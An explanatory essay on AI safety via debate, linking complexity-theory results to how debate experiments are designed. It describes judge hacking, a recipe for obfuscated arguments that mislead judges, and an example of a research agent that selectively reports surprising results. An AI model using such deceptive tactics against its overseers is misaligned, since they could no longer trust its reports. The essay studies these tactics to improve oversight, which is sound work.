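# Are the tests of AI debate hard enough? Complexity theory and the tasks used to check it

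## What debate is, and when a task needs it

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue for and against an answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a smaller model, decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), mainly as a way to train models. They hypothesized that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that a system rewarded for winning arguments would therefore learn to give true answers.

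Debate is meant to address the problem of scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define this as the ability to give a model reliable labels, rewards or critiques, and to keep doing so once the model reaches roughly human level. Much of today's training relies on ratings, which work as long as the rater can tell good work from bad. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a case where the rater may not be able to, in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science. Suppose the agent computes hundreds of subgroup statistics and writes up only the most surprising one. A rater who sees the finished paper may well reward it, and the agent then learns to report results selectively.

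### The game and its baselines

In the version Irving and his co-authors proposed, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. A turn is one statement by one debater and a round is one statement from each, so a three-round debate has six turns. After training, the system can give users just the answer, without a debate.

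Their everyday example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped listening here would side with Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. From the second turn on, each turn changes the judge's view, which settles only when one side has no reply that would change it again.

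The debaters follow one line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones, rather than listing the merits of Alaska and Bali. A debater who abandons the line ("Wait, no, Hawaii") concedes. One path can represent the whole tree because competent debaters each pick the branch where their opponent is weakest. Many recent experiments use a lopsided form of debate, in which a proposer writes a solution and a critic comments on it or attacks it.

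Researchers usually test whether having an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed. The judge may question the consultant before deciding. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to the ordinary situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Julian Michael, whose group introduced the baseline in 2023, says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that consultancy stands in for training on human feedback. The experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

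That makes consultancy rather easy to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They therefore add open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it would have chosen, and direct answering, where the judge gets no help. Direct answering is the more informative comparison, because if a judge does as well alone as after a debate, the debate has not helped.

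### The ideas from complexity theory

The case for longer debates comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and his co-authors replace the human judge with a fast algorithm and ask which problems it could solve by judging two very strong debaters. They call the results analogies and do not expect trainable systems to achieve everything the mathematics allows.

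An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square. For example, suppose a machine has 100 switches and a wiring diagram. Once someone has set all the switches, an algorithm can follow the wires to check in polynomial time whether the machine runs. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve.

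If the switches are left unset, the question becomes whether any setting makes the machine run. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, about 10³⁰, which is too many to try. But if the answer is yes, a helper can prove it by giving one working setting, which anybody can check quickly. NP is the class of problems where a yes answer has a certificate like this that is easy to check.

Now suppose the manufacturer sets half the switches and the customer sets the other half. The question is whether there is a factory setting such that, for every customer setting, the machine runs. Proposing a factory setting is no longer enough to prove that the answer is yes, because the setting has to work for all 2⁵⁰ customer settings. The switch from "there is" to "for every" is called an alternation. Adding an engineer creates a second alternation, because the question becomes whether there is a factory setting such that,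 for every customer setting, there is an engineer's setting that makes the machine run. The polynomial hierarchy is the series of complexity classes produced by adding alternations in this way, with P at the bottom, NP at the first level, and one more alternation at each level above that.

If the number of alternations can grow with the machine, until two opponents are setting all 100 switches one at a time, the problem moves beyond any fixed rung and into PSPACE. This is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One can decide the 100-switch contest by trying every line of play, one after another, keeping track only of the current line and a note for each switch. That could take longer than the age of the universe, but the notes would fit on a sheet of paper. PSPACE contains the whole hierarchy. Most theorists believe the rungs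 are all different, though nobody has proved it. In a debate, each further turn lets the same judge settle problems one rung higher.

In this picture, human judgement is an oracle, a box that answers a yes-or-no question such as "Is this paragraph misleading?" in a single step, without explaining how. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the computation corresponds to a plan in ordinary language, and each call to the oracle corresponds to asking a person about one point in the plan. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement as this kind of black box. Doing so lets theorists measure how much oversight a debate needs. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, for example, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect. But real judges get tired and favour confident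 prose, and a debater can win by exploiting these weaknesses without being right, which researchers call judge hacking.

### Nested verification structure

A judge can check a finished sudoku by going through its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, however hard the puzzle was to solve. A claim that White can force checkmate in four moves is harder to check. Alice, defending the claim, names the first move, and a novice cannot tell whether it is any good. Bob offers a reply that seems to hold, and Alice claims to have an answer to it. The novice cannot verify whether the line ends in checkmate until White's fourth move, which is the seventh turn.

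The chess claim has a nested verification structure, meaning that checking the answer depends on further disputed claims, which must themselves be checked, to a countable depth. A long answer does not necessarily have this structure. A fifty-line algebra solution may contain a single error, but if the judge can verify any one line, the critic can settle the matter with a single critique that points to the bad line. Li and colleagues' research agent comes closer to real nesting. It might defend a statistical assumption by saying that most correct published papers support it. Whether a given paper is correct is then a new dispute with its own evidence.

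In some tasks the depth is known exactly. Irving and his co-authors use the example of counting primes. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice says there are 173, and the judge can test whether a single number is prime but cannot count all the primes. Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If she gives the true figure of 97 for the lower half, she has to claim 76 for the upper half. The upper half has only 75, so Bob picks it. She splits that range, he picks again, and after ten rounds they are arguing about one number, which the judge tests. Each doubling of the range adds a round.

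The same example shows that how deep a debate must go depends on the judge. After five rounds only 32 numbers are in dispute, and a judge patient enough to test them all can stop there. If the debate ends after one round, the judge has to choose between 75 and 76 primes among 512 numbers, which is hardly easier than the original question. The judge's accuracy could stay flat for several more rounds, then jump once few enough numbers remained to test. An experiment limited to one, two or three rounds might cover only the flat part.

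### How experiments imitate a weaker judge

Researchers want to know how debate would work on systems that are more capable than their supervisors, but they need to know the right answers to score it. They usually handle this problem with sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues turned into a full experimental design. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts use the model, under some oversight method, to do the task as well as they can. The experts take no part until the end, when they mark the result.

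In practice most studies, including that first one, replace the experts with a dataset's answer key. Even then, sandwiching is hard to set up. Bowman's team recruited five people for each of two question-answering tasks, and on each task one recruit, without help, scored higher than the model. The researchers excluded both from the results because a method of helping people can't be tested on someone who doesn't need help.

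Debate experiments make the judge weaker than the debaters in two main ways. One is an information gap, where the debaters see material hidden from the judge. Typically, only the debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and they can show the judge quotations that a program has verified. The other is a capability gap, where everyone sees the same material but the judge is the weaker reasoner. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measure this gap by having each model attempt the problems alone. On one set of abstract grid puzzles, their debater solved 62.5% and their judge 12.5%. The gap was much smaller for another of their pairs on programming problems, where the debater solved 67.7% and the judge 59.0%.

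The gap in ability between debater and judge can also change during a study. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the debater started out slightly worse than its judge at the mathematics problems, but training soon made it better than the judge.

Irving raised the underlying question in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*: "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" In tests with a hidden story, the debaters know more because they have read it. Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that this limits what we can learn from such tests about the advantages the theory predicts, since future systems will probably surpass people in reasoning as well as in access to facts.

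A capability gap does not guarantee a deep task either. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) observe in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that earlier work often paid less attention to how complex the tasks were than to making the judge weaker than the debaters. They deliberately used structurally simple questions, on topics such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion, that are hard for a lay person because the facts are unfamiliar, not because they require a long chain of reasoning. Such questions suit a study of how people revise their beliefs, but they leave little for debaters to add in a fifth or sixth turn.

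### Two kinds of accuracy

Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is right, and proposer accuracy is how often the proposed answer is right. Suppose a proposer gets 90 questions out of 100 right and the judge accepts every answer. Judge accuracy is 90%, but the verdicts carry no information, and training on them would teach the proposer nothing about its ten mistakes. Elasky and colleagues therefore evaluate their judges with macro-F1, which scores performance on right and wrong answers separately and then averages the two. The judge in this example would get about 0.47, and a perfect judge would get 1.

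The two measures can also diverge during training. Proposer accuracy rises as long as better answers win more often than worse ones, even if the judge wrongly rejects many of both. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training signal, treats proposer accuracy as the measure that matters, because people will use the proposer. Most earlier experiments involved no training and report judge accuracy, so a finding that extra rounds "do not help" may refer to either measure.

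### When extra rounds do not help

Experiments often find no clear effect from shortening debates. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one, saw no significant change in judge accuracy, and called this a mildly negative sign. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and found no measurable effect.

The flat result may mean that the theory does not describe real debates. No experiment can refute a theorem about ideal players, but experiments can show that people and language models are too unlike those players for the theorem to matter. Weak debaters would produce the same result. In the prime-counting game, a Bob who cannot tell which half contains the false count has to guess, and more rounds only give him more chances to guess wrong. A weak judge would also produce it, because a judge who misjudges the one claim left at the end reaches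 the wrong verdict even if the debate narrowed the dispute perfectly.

Alternatively, the task may have been too shallow. If the judge can settle the dispute after one critique, a second round would add nothing even with flawless debaters and a flawless judge, so the experiment could not have detected the predicted benefit. Researchers can check for this before running any debates by working out how many exchanges it takes to get from the answer to something the judge can settle alone.

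## What the theorems predict about adding rounds

Irving and colleagues describe how each further turn moves the judge up the polynomial hierarchy. They model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads a question q and the debaters' statements, then outputs true or false. If the debaters write nothing, the judge computes only H(q). If Alice writes one statement x, the judge can settle any question of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) is true". If Bob then replies with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true".

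The table compares this progression with the formats experimenters commonly use. Irving and his co-authors use both "step" and "round" to mean a single statement, so their "two round games" have two turns.

| Turns | Question the judge can settle | Complexity class | Experimental format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does the judge accept the claim unaided? | P | Direct answering |
| 1 | Is there an x the judge accepts? | NP (first level) | Answer with an argument |
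| 2 | Is there an x that survives every y? | Second level | Answer, critique |
| 3 | Is there an x such that every y has an answering z? | Third level | Answer, critique, rebuttal |
| n (fixed) | The same, with n alternating choices | nth level | Debate with n turns |
| Growing with the question | The same, with as many choices as the question needs | PSPACE | Debate with no fixed limit |

In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker credits Stockmeyer and Wrathall with essentially showing in 1976 that a problem has a debate of k turns if and only if it lies in the kth level of the polynomial hierarchy. The "only if" matters most for experiments, because it limits what a debate with too few turns can decide. If a problem lies at the third level and no lower, a polynomial-time judge cannot settle all its cases in two turns, however capable the debaters are.

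### Why debate reaches PSPACE

The 2018 theorem covers debates whose length can grow with the question. For any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play over a polynomial number of turns gives the right answer. The proof is two sentences long because it uses the standard fact that every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a quantified Boolean formula. Such a formula introduces true-or-false variables through a chain of "there is" and "for every", then states a condition on their values. Alice chooses values for the "there is" variables, and Bob chooses values for the "for every" variables. The judge then substitutes these values and checks whether the condition holds.

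The rewriting works by repeated halving. Suppose a program runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but the contents of its memory always fit on one page. Alice claims that page S at the start leads to page T at the end. She is right if there is a page M for the midpoint such that every half of the run is correct, meaning that S leads to M and M leads to T. This condition uses one "there is" and one "for every" to reduce her claim to one about a run half as long. After 100 halvings, the claim concerns a single step, which the judge can check. So 200 turns, two for each halving, are enough to settle the outcome of a run that no computer could finish.

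This method fails when the simulation includes random events. Irving and his co-authors point out that if each step includes some noise, Alice could choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. The theorem holds again if the noise is fixed in advance as part of the question, but they think practical systems would probably fail to learn the resulting game.

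### A formula with three blocks of variables

Suppose a formula has 60 variables in three blocks of 20, x, y and z. Alice claims that there is a setting of x such that, for every setting of y, there is a setting of z for which the three together meet some condition. The judge can easily test the condition on one complete setting, but there are 2⁶⁰ complete settings.

Alice first announces her x. The judge now has to decide whether every y has a matching z, with up to 2⁴⁰ combinations of y and z to try. Bob then announces a y that he thinks has no match, which leaves up to 2²⁰ settings of z. Finally, Alice announces a z, and the judge tests the condition once. The times below are for a judge who tries every remaining combination.

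| Debate stops after | Combinations left | Computer, a billion tests a second | Person, one test a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing said | 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) | 36 years | 36 billion years |
| x | 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 18 minutes | 35,000 years |
| y | 2²⁰ (about a million) | A thousandth of a second | 12 days |
| z | 1 | Instant | 1 second |

In an hour, a person could test 3,600 values of z after Bob's turn. If only one value works, the person has about a one in 290 chance of finding it. The person's accuracy would therefore stay close to 50% after the first and second turns, then jump to 100% after the third. The computer doesn't need the third turn, and if it has 18 minutes, it doesn't need the second either.

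With ideal players, the judge can decide correctly after seeing only one complete setting out of 2⁶⁰. If Alice's claim is true, there is an x for which every y has a z that works. Alice plays that x, then answers Bob's y with a z that works. If the claim is false, every x has some y for which no z works, and Bob plays that y. The judge doesn't need to see the other settings or trust either player's account of them.

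For the same reason, long lists of alternatives don't require extra turns. If the judge can rank any two holiday destinations, a debate about the best one needs two turns whether there are ten candidates or a million. Alice names a place, and Bob names a better one if he can. A knockout tournament among a million candidates would take 20 rounds.

But following one path works only if losing one point loses the debate. Irving and his co-authors warn that people may not judge this way. Suppose Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. Under their rules she has won, but a human judge may still side with Bob because of the emotional point, which she didn't answer. If people judge this way, a debater has to answer everything, and the debate has to cover much more of the tree.

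### Where experimental formats fall on the table

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) assigns training methods to the same levels in an appendix. Imitating human demonstrations is level zero, and training on human ratings of answers is level one. At level two, people judge whether a critique of the answer is valid instead of judging the answer directly, and the model learns to give answers that have no valid critique. This matches the standard second-level problem of deciding whether there is an answer with no critique that people would recognise as valid. At level three, an assistant would critique the critiques and people would judge the result.

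In their 2026 study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues compare three formats: A (an answer), AB (an answer and a critique) and ABA (an answer, a critique and a rebuttal). These match the rows for one, two and three turns. The cheaper procedure that Elasky and colleagues recommend, in which a critic comments once and the judge then decides, has two turns.

Some debate formats are harder to match to a row of the table. A program or a proof can serve as x because the judge can check it, but the letter "C" on a multiple-choice test cannot. A debater who offers only the letter uses a turn without moving the debate off the top row. In many experiments, the two debaters also write at the same time, each seeing only the previous rounds. One such round has two turns but no reply, because Bob chooses his y without knowing Alice's x. Neither debater can answer the other until the second round.

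Extra rounds make consultancy no more powerful if the judge's questions are predictable, because the consultant can write out all the answers at the start. Drucker describes a 1992 result by Shamir showing that, for every problem in PSPACE, a single debater can convince a judge who asks random questions. In theory, this makes consultancy as powerful as debate. But the method requires rewriting the judge's procedure as algebra, which nobody can do with a person's judgement. The halving argument for debate needs only the judge's yes or no, so it still holds when the judge is a black box.

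### Cross-examination

A dishonest debater can treat a statement as true in one line of argument and false in another, and the judge doesn't notice because the judge sees only one line. Cross-examination is a rule meant to stop this. At any point, a debater may erase the opponent's memory of the current context and ask it to commit to whether a statement is true. If the answer contradicts what the opponent said in the main debate, the opponent receives a penalty.

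*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, gives the class for debate with cross-examination as NEXP instead of PSPACE. NEXP resembles NP, except that the certificate for a yes answer may be exponentially long. Suppose a short program describes a map of 2¹⁰⁰ countries, and Alice claims that the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. The colouring would be too long to write out. In an ordinary debate, Bob names a border and Alice can invent different colours for the countries on either side. With cross-examination, he asks one copy of Alice about the first country and another copy about the second. Neither copy knows which border he has in mind, so both have to answer from the same fixed colouring. If no valid colouring exists, theirs must give some pair of neighbours the same colour, and an ideal Bob can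 find that pair.

This gain comes from changing the rules, not from lengthening the exchange. An experiment that added both cross-examination and more rounds could not show which had helped.

### How little the judge has to read

The number of turns is also separate from how much of the debate the judge reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the Debate Query Complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, across the question and the transcript, for the honest side always to be able to win. In February 2026 they showed that the problems for which this number is O(log n), meaning at most a constant times the logarithm of the question's length n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with extra information of polynomial length that depends on the question's length but not its content.

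Their basic method is easiest to follow on a circuit with s gates, each combining two inputs into one output:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂(s) bits, then reads Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which takes 3 more.

The judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits in all. For a million gates that is about 23 bits, out of a transcript of more than a million. The judge then does one step of logic. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination too, though nobody's memory is involved.)

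This debate had two turns, one of them very long. For some circuits, the same paper gives a method that uses many short turns instead. Suppose a circuit has about a million AND and OR gates in 20 alternating layers, with an AND gate at the output, and Alice claims that the output is 0. An AND gate gives 0 only if one of its inputs is 0, so Alice points to that input. It comes from an OR gate, and if Bob thinks that gate gives 1, he points to an input that is 1. After 20 turns of one bit each, they reach a single bit of the question. The judge reads the 20 pointers and that bit, 21 bits in total. This is almost the same amount of reading as before, but with ten times as many turns.

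For problems in PSPACE, the proof keeps every turn of the ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the judge's calculation of the verdict, so that Bob can point to a mistake in it. The result therefore gives no reason to think that short debates are enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write of "only O(log n) steps" in their introduction, which a reader could easily take to mean turns, but their proof is about the number of bits the judge reads. Their definition doesn't limit the number of rounds. They show only that a judge who reads ℓ bits never needs more than 2^ℓ rounds, which for 23 bits allows more than eight million.

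Older results separate the two quantities even more sharply. Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor proved in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995) that a judge who tosses a few coins and reads a constant number of bits of the debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Drucker reports that Ko and Lin had shown the year before that a constant number is also enough at each fixed level of the hierarchy. A judge can therefore read the same small amount of a one-turn debate and of one with thousands of turns, and the longer debate still settles harder problems. These results don't count the bits the judge reads from the question, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues do.

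They offer a practical figure of around 20 queries for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem. This is best read as an order of magnitude. If every bit of the question can matter, the minimum is about 20, because a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach at most 2^ℓ places, and 2^20 is about a million. The upper limit depends on the size of the circuit needed to compute the verdict. For a circuit with n² gates, the formula gives 43 bits, which is still very few. They list whether debates between language models scale this way as an open problem.

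### What an experiment should find

The theory predicts that further rounds will add nothing if either side can end the dispute with a short statement that the judge can check. For example, if Alice says that 2,021 is prime and Bob replies that it equals 43 × 47, a judge who can multiply can already reach the right verdict, and a third turn cannot improve it.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on code and logic problems whose answers a program can verify. A critic can often refute wrong code by naming an input on which it fails, much as Bob named two factors. On these tasks, a single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate. The theory predicts this for shallow tasks, so the finding that rebuttals added little does not count against it. In two of the study's pairings of models, debate did not help at all, but that was because the critic was no better than the judge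 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

On a deep task, accuracy should jump after more turns when the judge is weaker, as it did for the person compared with the computer. Kenton and colleagues found something similar when they weakened the judge in their training study. A rebuttal helped the weakened judge more than the standard judge, and brought its validation accuracy close to that of the standard judge without a rebuttal. This result fits the prediction, but it also fits their simpler explanation that a weaker judge has more room to improve.

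**Longer statements can reduce the number of turns needed.** The debate about the number of primes below 1,024 took ten rounds because Alice split the range in two each time. If she could instead list the counts for 32 blocks of 32 numbers, two rounds would be enough, provided the judge can add up 32 figures. Bob would pick a block, Alice would say which of its numbers are prime, and Bob would pick one number from the block. An experiment that gives debaters several hundred words per turn may therefore have removed much of the need for more turns.

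An ideal judge can ignore statements that add nothing, so a longer debate should never be less accurate than a shorter one. If accuracy falls as rounds are added, the cause is the debaters or the judge, not the depth of the task.

A gain from extra rounds on a shallow task does not confirm the theorem either. Bob might miss the factors of 2,021 on his first turn and find them on his second. The extra round would have helped by giving him more time to think, and a longer first turn might have done the same.

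Experimenters can look for these patterns more directly by asking the judge for a verdict after every turn. Irving and his co-authors suggest this as a check on whether debates converge. If each new statement still changes the verdict at the very end, the method is not working. The verdict should settle at the third turn on the three-block formula and at the second on 2,021. They also want debaters to be able to argue that a question is too hard to resolve in the turns available. For example, Alice could claim that a game is too long to finish in 100 moves and prove it by holding out for 100 moves. Most experiments force the judge to pick a winner, so a judge who finds the question unsettled has to guess. If judges could answer "not settled", the share of such verdicts should shrink as rounds are added to a deep task and hardly change on a shallow one.

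Choosing suitable tasks is harder than these predictions suggest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a tension between tasks so simple that ordinary human ratings handle them well and tasks so complex that training with debate never gets started. An experiment on the simple tasks will show the predicted null result, while debaters on the complex tasks may play too badly for any theorem to apply.

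### What the theorems assume

The debaters in the theorem play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, an assumption that later theorists have tried to relax. The judge has limited computing power but never makes a mistake. A real judge who gets the last remaining claim wrong a fifth of the time will get the verdict wrong a fifth of the time, even with flawless debaters.

The theorem also allows a different judge for each problem. One first picks the problem, then designs an algorithm to judge debates about it. Experimenters instead have to take a person or a model as they find them and hope that this judge suits the task. Irving and his co-authors infer from the theory that a threshold of judging ability exists beyond which only the strength of the debaters limits debate. They say it is an open empirical question whether people are above it.

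The prediction that extra turns help also rests on the unproved belief that the levels of the hierarchy differ. If P equaled PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge could settle all of these problems without a debate. If every problem with short proofs of "yes" also had short proofs of "no", the hierarchy would collapse to its first level, and a debate with any fixed number of turns would let the judge settle no more problems than a debate with one turn.

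Finally, complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows as its cases get larger, so a fixed benchmark has no informative complexity class. A program could store the answers to a 500-question test and look them up in constant time, which would put the test in P however hard its questions are. The same goes for chess on the ordinary board, which has a finite number of positions. Likewise, the family of all three-block formulas belongs to the third level, but a single formula with 60 variables belongs to no particular level. A class also reflects the hardest cases in a family, and those in a dataset may be easy. For example, if no setting of the variables meets a formula's condition, the formula is false whatever the players choose, and a judge may be able to see that immediately.

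Experimenters can still vary the size of the problem. If each block of the formula has 5 variables, 32 settings are left after two turns. With 10 variables, 1,024 are left, and with 20, about a million. A judge who can test 1,100 settings should do well with two turns on the first two sizes but need a third turn for the last. A benchmark with a single size and a single number of rounds can't show whether the judge does better with more rounds.

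## What changes when debaters have limited computation

Extra rounds make lying safer if Bob cannot tell which half of each range contains the false count and has to guess. In the prime-counting debate, he has one chance in 1,024 of following the lie through all ten rounds. In the proof of the PSPACE theorem, which has 100 halvings, his chance is about one in 10³⁰.

### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on human debates about physics problems. The judges were online workers who had passed a critical reasoning test but missed at least one easy physics question, so they needed the debaters' help. Each debater supported an answer with a few sub-claims and could object to the opponent's. The debate then moved to one disputed sub-claim, which its defender broke down further, and whoever won the last exchange won the debate.

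Barnes and Christiano found rules to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, they used cross-examination against debaters who shifted their definitions. To keep debates from going in circles, they deducted part of a debater's score for choosing the next sub-claim. But they found no rule against what they called obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest debater gives a long argument for the wrong answer. The argument must contain a false step, but neither side can find it with reasonable effort.

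In one problem, about a ball attached to a pole, the honest debater knew that the opponent's answer was wrong but could only doubt all of the opponent's sub-claims equally. Somebody who knew only that the conclusion was false would have given the same probabilities. This can happen because experts often reach the right answer by a different route from the opponent's. A conservation law, for example, may give the answer in two lines without showing which of forty statements about forces is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, for every physics problem they had studied, a dishonest debater could build an argument with an error this hard to find.

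They also gave a recipe in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend F, which is false. She picks a statement P that has an even chance of being true and that neither debater can settle. She then makes two claims, "P" and "if P, then F". Exactly one of them is false. If P is true, it is the second, because F is false; otherwise it is the first. Bob knows that one of the claims is false, but he would have to settle P to say which. Alice can split each claim again in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

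*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from number theory. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal a factor. Bob would have to factor the number to find an interval that contains one. If the number were 2,021, he could refute Alice in one turn by naming the factors 43 and 47. If it has 600 digits, the same claim becomes an obfuscated argument. Whether a task is shallow therefore depends on what the debaters can compute as well as on the task's form.

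The judge cannot simply side with a debater who says "there is a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument, which can be just as long as an obfuscated one. If the judge checks a few steps of an obfuscated argument, they will almost always be correct, as they would be in a correct argument.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. This class resembles NP, except that the judge may toss coins and has a small chance of error. Debate therefore stays near the first rung of the ladder of turns and complexity classes, however many turns the debaters take.

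### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her argument in full, like the list of gate outputs in the circuit example, so that the judge checks only the one step that Bob disputes. If the argument has T steps, the honest side needs a number of operations roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

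The guarantee assumes that Alice can write the argument out in steps that people could check. Bob can then find any flaw by reading the whole argument. This version takes two turns however long the argument is, so researchers who use it in an experiment have no reason to expect a gain from more rounds.

A second version of the protocol allows for variation in human judgements. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this estimate, human raters assess the study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them see a flaw. The number of ratings needed depends on how much errors in the judgements can affect the conclusion. If shifting every judgement by one percentage point can shift the conclusion by at most K points, the judge needs a number of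 ratings proportional to K². For an argument of a million steps, the saving disappears once K reaches about 1,000, because the judge then needs roughly as many ratings as there are steps.

A constant number can still be very large. When K is 1, the judge in the published protocol estimates one probability to within 1/600, using roughly 20 million samples. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

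Writing everything out also gives up much of what made debate attractive. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of software, where the programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A very capable AI system might also reach conclusions that no argument of manageable length could establish in steps people can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left such cases as an open problem in 2023.

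### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers proposed in 2025, brings recursion back but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
4. That sub-claim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the steps until they reach one that the judge can settle.

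Alice earns points when Bob's new estimates conflict with his earlier ones in the direction she predicted, and again at the end if the judge's verdict shows that he was wrong in that direction. She loses points if she gets the direction wrong. Later rounds are worth more.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true, which lets him reject her conclusion without contradicting himself. Alice earns almost nothing, because whichever sub-claim she picks is probably true. Bob's estimate for it is then off by only 10 percentage points, or by about one point if she obfuscates again in the next round.

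But Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim. If Alice's conclusion needs all ten sub-claims and all ten are true, he can still insist that one is false, with only 10 points of error on each. To win, an honest Alice needs a stable decomposition, in which small errors in the sub-claims cannot overturn the conclusion. The paper calls a decomposition ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, and a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

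An honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim and has a stable decomposition can guarantee a positive average score, whatever Bob does. If she lies, some Bob with not much more computing power than hers can keep her score low, even when her decomposition is unstable. The protocol therefore errs on the side of rejecting true claims.

The guarantees hold on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so the paper recommends training Bob several times for every update to Alice. The bound on Bob's work also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims, q, because he needs a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. It contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. In a discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving added that Bob must know what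 Alice knows. If Alice is a stronger model, she may find arguments that he cannot defend against.

The original proof contained an error in its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and became coauthors on the July 2026 version.

Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change anybody's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the problem as telling certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, which a protocol that rejects both does not solve. She also noted that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Brown-Cohen and Irving can answer with their result that a stable argument exists whenever the basic claims have enough independent pieces of evidence. They leave open how often people can find such evidence, or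 recognise that it is independent.

### Sampling from a vote

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol that covers the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states which are true. Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random to debate next, so he never has to know which one is false.

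Their example is the research agent that defends a statistical assumption by saying that most papers in the field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them are correct and support her. If she is wrong that a majority do, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about a quarter, of finding a false one.

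Fractional block sensitivity is one divided by the best chance Bob can guarantee himself of picking one of Alice's errors, wherever she has placed them. Here it is about 4. Bob calculates both this number and the probability with which he should pick each sub-claim by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Fractional block sensitivity equals the ρ in the definition of stability.

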